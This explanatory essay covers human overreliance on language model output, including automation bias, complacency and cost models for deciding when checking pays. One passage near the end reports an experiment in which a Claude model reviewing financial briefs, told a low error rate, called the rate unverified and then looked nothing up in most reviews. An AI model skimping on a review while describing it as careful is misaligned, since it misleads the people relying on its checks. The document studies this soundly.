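# How the risks of language models change when people stop questioning their output

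## What does it mean to question a model's output?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text in response to a request. People use them to draft court filings, summarise medical records, write software and look things up, and some of what the models produce is wrong. A wrong sentence does most of its harm when a person or another program acts on it. The risk therefore depends on how often a model errs and how often somebody notices the error in time. Long before language models existed, psychologists and engineers were studying how people notice errors in cockpits and control rooms, and many of today's terms come from that work.

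Developers often train a language model in two stages, which are outlined in the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. They first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then adjust it to produce answers that human raters prefer. The model does not look up facts when it predicts the next word, and the second stage reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. A legal citation, for example, gives two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report and a page number. A model trained on thousands of citations can generate another in the same form whether or not the case exists. When a model presents false content as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. A hallucination reads as smoothly as the true sentences around it because the same process produced both.

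Suppose a lawyer asks a model to draft a court brief. The draft cites twelve cases. Eleven are real and support her argument, but the twelfth does not exist.

### The basic terms

Critical engagement means questioning, checking or correcting a model's output before acting on it. The lawyer engages critically if she looks up all twelve cases in a legal database, or if she finds the twelfth suspiciously convenient and asks a colleague about it. The closest published definition is in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026), which develops a 13-item questionnaire over six studies with 1,341 people. The questionnaire covers verification, motivation to learn how the models work, and reflection on the consequences of relying on them. People with higher scores checked more often and in more varied ways, and they judged a chatbot's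 claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. However, the questionnaire measures a lasting disposition, while critical engagement is what a person does with a particular output, so a lawyer with a high score can still file a brief without reading it.

What she does with each citation has four possible results. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, set them out in a grid, which looks like this for the brief:

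| | She keeps the citation | She strikes it out |
|---|---|---|
| The case is genuine | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The case is invented | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is correct and useful. The client may then lose a good precedent, or pay for a night of work that the draft had made unnecessary. Overreliance is accepting wrong output. The definition in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also includes delegating a task that the model should not be given. If the lawyer lets the model decide whether her client should accept a settlement, she may be overrelying even if the answer is sensible.

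The grid records whether the case exists and what she did about it, but not whether she checked. If all twelve cases had been genuine, a lawyer who filed the draft unread would count as relying on it appropriately. Passi and colleagues address this problem with a distinction from the researchers Fok and Weld. Under an outcome-graded definition, relying on the output is appropriate if the output was right, while under a strategy-graded definition it is appropriate if the system could be expected to do better than the person. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 60% of the time and gets advice from a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If unsure, this person should obviously follow the system, but under the outcome-graded definition that decision is inappropriate on the rare occasions when the system is wrong.

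Most studies grade by outcome because researchers can count outcomes. Those counts can't show whether the lawyer was careless, which depends on how often the model invents cases, how long it takes to look one up, and how much a false citation would harm her client.

Two further terms describe how wrong output gets past a capable person. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own judgement. The lawyer shows it if she remembers that the appeal court decided the point the other way but still leaves the draft unchanged. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. The lawyer shows it if she stops opening the database after forty drafts without errors. Researchers typically treated the two as separate problems until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the studies of both and proposed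 that attention explains them both. According to the review, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, and the term implies no fault. Writing a shopping list is one example. The lawyer offloads the search for precedents when she asks for a draft, and she can offload part of the checking too, by running the citations through a second program. Lau and colleagues likewise say that tools can make verification in general easier, and that practice can turn it into a habit that takes little effort.

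### Trust and reliance

Trusting a model is different from relying on it. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Workload, confidence in one's own skill and lack of time can all break the link between trust and action.

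A lawyer may distrust a model and still rely on it because the court's filing system closes in twenty minutes. Her colleague may think the model is excellent and still look up every case because the firm requires it. A survey of how much each of them trusts the model would wrongly suggest that the colleague is the greater risk. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures researchers use, makes the related criticism that subjective measures may capture only how people perceive a system, without validating how they rely on it.

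Lee and See also describe overtrust, which exceeds what a system can do, and distrust, which falls short of it. Trust can also be too coarse to distinguish between a system's abilities. A lawyer who has watched a model write clear prose for months may trust its citations just as much, although the two abilities are largely unrelated. Her average level of trust might be about right while her trust in the citations is much too high.

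### From autopilots to GPT-4

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people deal with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the automation poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they traced much of it to false alarms. If designers set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, most of its warnings are false and operators stop responding. Similarly, a lawyer would soon ignore the warnings of a citation checker that flagged half of all genuine cases. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how that affects human performance. An example would be a law firm that cut review time in half because drafts now arrive in minutes.

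The accidents behind this vocabulary involved machines built for narrow tasks. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not intervene. Lee and See also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of using them. Underreliance was part of the subject from the beginning, although most studies now look for overreliance.

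OpenAI applied the idea to language models in its 2023 system card for GPT-4. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 hallucinated less than the latest GPT-3.5 model. It scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding false statements about the world, such as an invented court case, and 29 points higher at avoiding additions to a document the user had supplied, such as a witness who was not in the case file being summarized. Still, OpenAI argued that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people test a model on subjects they know, find it reliable, and then trust it on subjects where they could not spot a mistake. In the card's section on overreliance, OpenAI concludes more generally that as errors become harder to detect and trust grows, "users are less likely to challenge or verify the model's responses".

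This was a forecast, and the section gives no figures for how often anyone checked GPT-4's answers. Later models have since replaced GPT-4. People who cite the section tend to leave out OpenAI's observation that GPT-4 often hedged, and that some of its early studies suggested hedging could itself encourage overreliance, because users came to trust a model that seemed cautious. If so, a lawyer who sees the model express doubt about two of twelve citations may assume the other ten are safe. Researchers can separately test the forecast's two claims, that people check less as a model improves and that the remaining errors are harder to see. Neither claim establishes whether total harm rises or falls, since a better model also makes fewer errors.

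### How researchers measure reliance

The most direct method is to plant errors in a model's output and see how many people catch. Suppose researchers give the twelve-case draft to 50 lawyers and 30 of them strike out the invented case. The detection rate, meaning the share of the model's errors that reviewers catch, is 60%, leaving 20 uncaught errors. The same exercise can show underreliance. The 50 drafts contain 550 genuine citations, and if the lawyers strike out 22 of them, they have wrongly rejected 4%. This second rate is needed because a lawyer who struck out every citation would have a perfect detection rate.

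In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people recruited from two universities to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot. The researchers had seeded the chatbot's answers with plausible falsehoods, and they measured overreliance by how much those falsehoods affected the final submissions. They also used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling and copying, so they could compare participants' submissions with their behaviour. People who overrelied tended to skip the initial reading of the task and to paste whole sections. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the falsehood.

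The design gives researchers good control, but the absolute detection rate it produces is doubtful. The team set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot, and told them to use it. The detection rate also depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are to see, which researchers choose.

A simpler measure is agreement, or how often a person's final answer matches the model's. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when ChatGPT's first response was wrong, participants' final answers matched it in 9 instances and differed in 4. The sample was tiny, and the paper gives these numbers only for context. Agreement also doesn't show whether the model misled people or they would have made the same mistake alone.

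Psychologists separate them by having people answer a question, see the advice, and answer again. Say the lawyer answers 30 yes-or-no questions of law and the model disagrees with her on 10. She changes her answer on 6 of those 10, so her switch fraction is 0.6. This measures how much the advice influenced her, but not whether she was right to follow it. Suppose the model was right on 7 of the 10. She switched on 4 of those 7, so she underrelied on it three times. She also switched on 2 of the 3 where it was wrong, so she overrelied twice. She ends with 5 of the 10 right, up from 3, but she would have had 7 if she had switched every time.

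For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A lawyer expects damages of $200,000, a language model's estimate is $300,000, and she revises hers to $275,000. She has moved across $75,000 of the $100,000 gap, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it. This weight increases her error from $20,000 to $55,000 if the court awards $220,000, but reduces it from $90,000 to $15,000 if the court awards $290,000.

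### Why long text defeats these measures

These measures work best when the person has an answer of their own and the advice is plainly right or wrong. The lawyer asked for a draft brief because she had not written one, so she has no first answer from which to measure a switch, and the draft she received is mostly right. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that with language models the unit of reliance varies, since a person may accept a topic, question a sentence within it and keep a single phrase. The lawyer might rewrite the introduction, keep the order of the arguments and remove the invented case while leaving in place the argument that rested on it. Neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes that. Reliance is even harder to label in a conversation, because she may go through ten rounds of requests and revisions, and the model may have started to influence how she frames the dispute in the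 second round.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that models were more accurate early in a long answer than later, and that earlier mistakes were correlated with more later ones. Where 15% of the preceding statements were wrong, only about half of those that followed were correct. The early errors may not have caused the later ones, since a hard subject could produce both. Either way, if the lawyer looks up the first three citations and finds them sound, she has checked the part of the draft where errors are least likely.

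Researchers have proposed replacements, each with its own weakness. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) measures how much of the model's text a person adopts by computing how similar the finished text is to the model's suggestions. Similarity is a good measure of influence, but eleven genuine citations raise the score just as the invented one does. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by whether the user achieved their goal. That suits tasks with no correct answer, such as career advice, but a lawyer can lose a case for reasons unrelated to her brief. They further suggest recording whether people open sources and ask follow-up questions, which comes closest to observing critical engagement itself.

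Sceptics say the known harms from overreliance are isolated cases, but Ibrahim and colleagues reply that researchers have lacked valid methods for finding more. That might explain why evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that overreliance is widespread. They also had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Incidents involving overreliance rose in number as AI spread, but their share of all incidents was sustained rather than new. Growing use and reporting would explain this pattern at least as well as growing carelessness. Better evidence would have to follow people over time, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that existing metrics mostly capture one-off interactions, which are too short to show whether people check less after many correct outputs.

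## When do people stop questioning model outputs?

People who consult a chatbot about a puzzle usually give its answer as their own, even when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured this in three experiments and pooled the data, which covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all three experiments.

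Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes some thought. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window next to each question. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

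### How often people follow a wrong answer

In the basic experiment, 121 people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 people with access to one got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include the nearly half of questions on which participants never opened the chat window. When they did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot adopted its answer in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%.

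Shaw and Nave call adopting a model's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". However, the follow rate overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong. If participants who left the chat window closed did as well as that group, those who consulted a faulty chatbot got about 19% right, so consulting it lowered their score by roughly 27 points. Most of their other mistakes would have happened without it. The effect may be smaller still, since the people who asked for help may have been worse at these puzzles to begin with.

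The answers also don't show how much thought went into them. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as surrendering, just like someone who copied the number.

The evidence is clearer that participants didn't sense the problem. Those with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose, so they had little reason to check.

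A chatbot that is wrong half the time is unlike the tools most people use at work. Seven puzzles in one sitting are also too few for people to become complacent the way they do with a system that has worked for months. Shaw and Nave list the single session and the narrow task among their study's limitations.

### Confidence in the model and in oneself

Some people were much easier to mislead than others. In the pooled data, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had more than four times the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it. The odds were about half as high for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and a little over a third as high for those who did well on a two-minute reasoning test.

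Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey of 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks from their own work and said they had thought critically in 555 (59%). For each task, they also rated from one to five how confident they were that the AI could do it, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the result.

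Workers had about half the odds of reporting critical thinking for each extra point of confidence in the AI. If a worker had a 60% chance of reporting it, a similar worker with one more point of confidence would have about a 43% chance. The odds were about 30% higher for each point of confidence workers had in their own ability to do the task, and 36% higher for each point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the output. Whether the task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice made no significant difference.

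General trust in AI made no significant difference either, once the analysis included the ratings for each task. It was a strong predictor in the puzzle experiments, but Shaw and Nave did not ask participants how good they thought the chatbot was at each puzzle, so their measure of general trust may have partly reflected that belief.

The most common reason workers gave for not thinking critically, cited by 83 of the 319, was that they trusted or relied on the tool. Some of them said it had done well on similar tasks before, which may explain their confidence. One had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and didn't think to check the result, because they considered the task simple and were sure ChatGPT could do it. Others doubted themselves and accepted the output by default.

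Lack of expertise was a separate obstacle. Fifty-eight people said they found it hard to inspect the output, often because they didn't know the subject. Someone who asks for a translation into a language they can't read can't judge it, however motivated they are. Trials with physicians are a better test of whether expertise, rather than confidence, protects people.

Seniority may also affect whether people question model outputs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports a workplace survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI more than themselves. But this comparison only covers trust, and an executive who trusts a model more than herself may have staff who check its output.

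### What workers' own accounts leave out

In written answers to Lee and colleagues' survey, 114 of the 319 workers described comparing the model's output with outside sources, such as a hospital's guidelines or a web search. Only 23 described checking the references that the model had cited. Another 125 described testing the output against a clear requirement, for example by running the code. These counts are probably too low, since some people will have checked without mentioning it.

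Six of the survey's seven authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the Copilot assistants that some participants used. Microsoft's commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt the main result, because a link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking would not help it sell Copilot.

A bigger problem is that the 59% measures how often participants said they had thought critically, not the share of outputs that workers verify. The researchers first showed participants examples of what critical thinking could mean, and they counted activities such as setting a goal or rewording a prompt. Participants also chose which tasks to describe. A worker who had missed an invented statistic would not know it, so this kind of survey can't measure how often workers catch errors.

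It also cannot show causation. Confidence in the model may lead people to check less, but people may also be confident because the task is easy, in which case they are right to spend less time on it. Similarly, Lee and colleagues point out that workers who use a model's text without editing it may have read it carefully and decided it was good enough.

### Low stakes

Fifty-five of the workers said they had not thought critically because the task was trivial, such as writing a social media post or summarizing meeting minutes. Fear of consequences was the most common motive for thinking critically, mentioned by 116 people. One was a pharmacist who double-checked a document for her professional registration because mistakes could lead to suspension.

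Whether people question a model's output depends on how serious the task looks to them. Meeting minutes can seem trivial, even though someone may later use them to settle what the meeting agreed. It also depends on whether people think checking is their responsibility. Eleven people said that checking wasn't part of their job, and one of them, who wrote marketing copy with ChatGPT, left it to another part of the team. That can be a sensible division of labour, but it fails if those colleagues assume that the writer has already checked.

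To test the effect of stakes, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and gave about half of them $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer. They also told this group immediately after each question whether their answer was right. The group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither payment nor feedback. It also followed correct advice slightly more often, so its members were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

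The paid group still followed the faulty chatbot more often than not, and it lowered their accuracy at least as much as it lowered the unpaid group's. Without a chatbot, the paid group got 64.2% of questions right. With a faulty chatbot available, they got 45.5%, a drop of 19 points. The unpaid group dropped 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, which accounts for much of their improvement when the chatbot was wrong.

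The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. This matters outside the laboratory because employers can raise the stakes, but instant feedback is rare in most jobs. A lawyer, for example, may not find out that a citation was false until months later, or may never find out.

Little other experimental evidence exists on whether people question output more when the stakes are higher. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to false output while working on a task, and found none that compared a high-risk topic with a low-risk one in the same design. Studies of medical questions, for example, used only medical questions. It is plausible that people check a dosage more carefully than a film recommendation, but none of the reviewed studies measured the difference.

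### Deadlines

Forty-four of the workers in Lee and colleagues' survey said they lacked the time to think critically. One, a sales representative with a daily quota, reported using AI to save time and not having "much room to ponder over the result".

The experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed. Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and let another 257 take as long as they liked. Those with the time limit followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time and those without it 74.6%, which is not a reliable difference. In the pooled analysis, however, time pressure roughly tripled the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it, though the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

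These results are easier to reconcile if rejecting an answer and correcting it are separate steps. Under time pressure, the share of people in the pooled data who rejected the wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. The share who rejected it but still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. So people in a hurry could still suspect the chatbot was wrong, but they were less likely to work out the right answer themselves.

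Longer tasks also raise the question of whether people use the extra time to check. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. A company that had contaminated the local water was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to decide whether to accept and justify their decision in an essay, using seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it or none of it.

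The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember and earned one point for each correct summary.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall score, 30 minutes |
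|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it at the end, but not significantly better ones than those who never had it. When people had 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end scored higher than those who had it from the start. None of the differences between groups at 30 minutes was statistically significant, but the effect of access did depend significantly on the time available. People who had the chatbot throughout also remembered significantly less than people who worked without it.

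With the extra 20 minutes, people who had started alone opened many more documents while writing and added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who had the chatbot from the start barely did more of either. This suggests that a longer deadline doesn't by itself get people to engage critically again once a model has framed the problem.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether people catch errors, since the researchers found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented a document. The closest measure was a test of whether participants could tell which sources were trustworthy. Given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout judged 34.0% of the documents correctly, compared with 44.3% for people without it. Zhi and colleagues advise caution in interpreting these results because the effects were modest.

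They also asked participants to rate their own critical thinking. These ratings hardly varied between the groups, even where the essays and recall scores differed greatly. A survey like Lee and colleagues' could therefore miss a decline in the quality of people's thinking, because respondents would not notice it.

### Fluent answers and trusted sponsors

Hallucinations read as smoothly as true statements, so readers can't detect them by style. They have to notice that an answer contradicts itself or conflicts with something they already know. Research on deception cited by Blanchard and colleagues suggests that people in a cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

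*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues, who cite this finding, suggest that explanations make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Explanations may have contributed to the high follow rates in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, where every faulty answer came with one. Shaw and Nave did not test answers without explanations, so the size of any contribution is unknown.

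Blanchard and colleagues' review is mainly about what they call organisation-backed advisers, such as an airline's service chatbot, a hospital's medical assistant or an employer's internal help tool. People will probably check these less. A patient might reasonably assume that the hospital has tested its own chatbot, and an organisation that promotes a tool as reliable encourages people to assume its output has already been checked.

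But this is still mostly a hypothesis. Direct studies of such advisers are rare, and most of the evidence in the review comes from related settings such as web search, quizzes and simulated advice. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet established whether these advisers reduce scrutiny compared with an ordinary search. A direct test would show people the same wrong answer with and without the hospital's name on it, and record who looked the answer up.

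Few existing studies would have detected the effect anyway. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). All 18 studies they classify examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. A study that records only the decision can't distinguish a patient who believed a chatbot's advice from one who doubted it but couldn't reach a nurse to ask.

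### When people distrust AI

In other settings, people are quick to reject work that involved AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments by Samuel Meyers and colleagues, published that year in *The Leadership Quarterly*. Supervisors knew whether an employee had used AI and decided whether to trust the employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had.

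An employer's policy seems to affect the size of this penalty, although accounts of the study differ. Blizovsky (2026) reports on the Hebrew-language science site *Hayadan* that trust fell even where the employer allowed AI, and that the loss stopped being statistically significant only where the employer explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann writes that the penalty also exists in workplaces that encourage AI. The accounts may differ partly because a smaller loss of trust could remain in those workplaces without being large enough for the experiment to confirm.

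The distrust extends beyond supervisors. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on what happens when people disclose that they used AI. The experiments covered work from communications to art, and people from professors to analysts, as well as investment funds. Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* reports that there were more than 5,000 participants and that disclosure lowered trust every time.

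These findings show that people don't always believe what a model produces, but they are weaker evidence that people check it. The supervisors reacted to an employee's use of AI, and a manager who dismisses a sound report for that reason is relying on AI too little. The penalty could even reduce checking, because it gives employees a reason to hide their use of AI, and a manager who doesn't know AI was used won't know to look more closely.

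Much of the contrast with the puzzle experiments may arise because the supervisors were judging somebody else's decision to use a chatbot, while Shaw and Nave's participants chose to ask it themselves. The same manager could distrust a subordinate's AI-assisted report and accept a chatbot's answer to her own question. An experiment that put the same people in both positions would test this.

Some participants in the puzzle experiments also resisted relying on the chatbot. In the experiment with the 30-second limit, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and whether it was right or wrong made no significant difference to their scores. In the basic experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Following the chatbot was also reasonable overall, because even with about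 half of its answers wrong, people who had access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those who worked alone.

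## How does less checking change the amount of harm?

When people check less, more of a model's errors get past them. How much harm follows also depends on how often the model is wrong, how much people use it and what each mistake costs. A simple formula combines these:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − d) × L

The expected harm is N × p × (1 − d) × L, where N is the number of outputs people use, p is the share that contain an error, d is the share of those errors that people catch, and L is the average loss from an uncaught error. Suppose an accountancy firm uses a language model to draft 1,000 letters to clients. If 2% of the drafts contain a mistake, staff catch half of those, and each mistake that reaches a client costs £500, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) × £500 = £5,000.

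OpenAI forecast in 2023 that people would check less as models improved. If a new model halves the error rate and the staff stop checking altogether, the two changes cancel out and the expected harm is still £5,000. With any smaller drop in checking, the harm would fall.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking also takes time. A check prevents a loss only if the draft contains an error and the checker finds it. If q is the chance that a check catches an error that is there, the average check saves p × q × L, so a person gains by checking when

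p × q × L > c

where c is the cost of the check. The detection rate d covers all the drafts, including those nobody looked at, so it equals q only if somebody checks every one.

Suppose an accountant has 100 letters drafted by a language model. Checking a letter costs £10 of her time and catches an error 80% of the time, and an uncaught error costs £500. When the model gets 4% of letters wrong, the average check saves 0.04 × 0.8 × £500 = £16, which is more than it costs, so she checks them all. On average, she catches 3.2 of the 4 errors, and the remaining 0.8 cost £400. With £1,000 for checking, the total is £1,400, compared with £2,000 if she had checked nothing.

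Suppose a better model gets 1% of letters wrong. A check now saves £4 on average but still costs £10, so she stops checking. One error per 100 letters gets through, up from 0.8, but the total cost falls to £500. If she had kept checking, 0.2 errors would have got through, at a total cost of £1,100.

This is the basic case for checking less as models improve. Counting only uncaught errors would make it look as if the better model had made things worse. The accountant's own error rate also matters. If 3% of the letters she wrote herself contained a mistake, her clients now receive fewer wrong letters than before she had the model.

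The case for checking depends heavily on how much an uncaught error costs. With these numbers, checking saves money when the error rate is above 2.5%. If an uncaught error cost £500,000, checking would save money at any error rate above 0.0025%, or one error in 40,000 outputs.

Checks can also vary in length. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats a check as a search with diminishing returns. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, five minutes of checking catches 63% of errors and ten minutes catches 86%. In the paper's main example, a caught error takes ten minutes to repair and an uncaught one takes ten hours to undo. Checking then saves time on average when the error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

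When the model's error rate is above 0.85%, a worker who knows that rate leaves the same 0.85% of errors in her finished work, however good the model is. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, she cuts her checking from about 12 minutes to 4, but her finished work is no more accurate. Its quality improves only when the model's error rate drops below 0.85% and she stops checking. The exact result depends on the assumed pattern of diminishing returns, and Lijo found that uncaught errors drift up or down under other patterns.

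### When someone else bears the loss

So far the accountant has counted the full £500 loss from each error. Suppose she bears only a quarter of it and her clients bear the rest. At an error rate of 4%, a check now saves her 0.04 × 0.8 × £125 = £4, which is less than it costs her, so she stops checking and all 4 errors per 100 letters get through. For every 100 letters, she is £600 better off than if she had checked them all, and her clients are £1,200 worse off.

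She gains from checking only when the error rate is above 10%. The table compares her with an accountant who bears the whole loss. Total cost is given per 100 letters and includes the time spent checking and everybody's losses.

| Error rate | Uncaught errors, full loss | Total cost, full loss | Uncaught errors, quarter of loss | Total cost, quarter of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2.2 | £2,100 | 2.2 | £2,100 |
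| 9% | 1.8 | £1,900 | 9.0 | £4,500 |
| 4% | 0.8 | £1,400 | 4.0 | £2,000 |
| 2% | 2.0 | £1,000 | 2.0 | £1,000 |
| 1% | 1.0 | £500 | 1.0 | £500 |

When the model's error rate is below 2.5%, neither accountant checks its output, which is reasonable. Between 2.5% and 10%, the accountant who bears a quarter of the loss skips checks that would have saved her clients more than they cost her. When the error rate falls from 11% to 9%, she stops checking and the total cost more than doubles.

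*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives the same kind of result for a worker who decides how much to delegate to an AI and how carefully to verify its output. Because the worker and the employer gain and lose different amounts from the outcome, some workers delegate too much and check too little from the employer's point of view, even though they are unbiased and know exactly how good the AI is. Workers who verify well gain the most from AI, and small differences in verification skill can change a worker's best choice from doing the task alone to delegating it, with or without a check, so oversight can collapse suddenly.

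This theoretical result doesn't establish how often workers are in this position, but it means an employer can't assume that people who skip checks are careless or deceived. They may be responding to who pays for mistakes, which liability rules can change.

Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes both someone who once sent a colleague an unchecked lunch invitation and someone who regularly files unchecked accounts.

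### When people misjudge the error rate

The accountant also needs to know p, which nobody can work out by reading a draft. In this example, misjudging it in either direction adds £600 to the total cost. If she believes that a model with a 4% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time, she stops checking and the cost rises from £1,400 to £2,000. If she believes that a model with a 1% error rate is wrong 4% of the time, she checks everything and the cost rises from £500 to £1,100.

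The difference in harm between trusting a model too much and trusting it too little is larger when people can choose how long to check. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes on a task, but the extra uncaught errors leave everyone 33.5 minutes worse off overall. This applies where the true error rate is high enough that she still checks a little. Underestimating the model by a factor of ten wastes only about 7 minutes, so it is less harmful to be too suspicious.

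Lijo tested overtrust in AI reviewers, so his results are not direct evidence about people. A Claude model reviewed 40 short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then looked nothing up.

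The only way to learn p is to check. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule that a person needs about 3 ÷ threshold outputs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below that threshold. For the accountant's 2.5% threshold, that is about 120 letters. Because her checks miss a fifth of errors, she would need about 150 letters in which she found none. The letters also have to be of the same kind, since she can learn little about errors in tax advice from a clean record on payment reminders. She should probably restart the count when the firm switches to a new model.

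### When a few errors cause most of the loss

An average loss of £500 can come from very different mistakes. Suppose nine errors in ten are wrong dates that cost £50 each, and the tenth is wrong tax advice that costs £4,550. If the accountant catches every wrong date but never the wrong advice, her checks find 90% of errors. At an error rate of 4%, each check saves an average of £1.80, because the errors she catches cost only £50 each. The formula gives £18 because it assumes that the errors she catches cost £500 on average.

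A reviewer would do better to skip the dates and spend the time checking the advice. If an uncaught error in a letter of tax advice costs £5,000, and a £10 check catches 80% of such errors, checking these letters saves money as long as more than 0.25% of them contain an error. Cutting checks on all work is therefore riskier than cutting them only on low-stakes work, even if both save the same number of hours.

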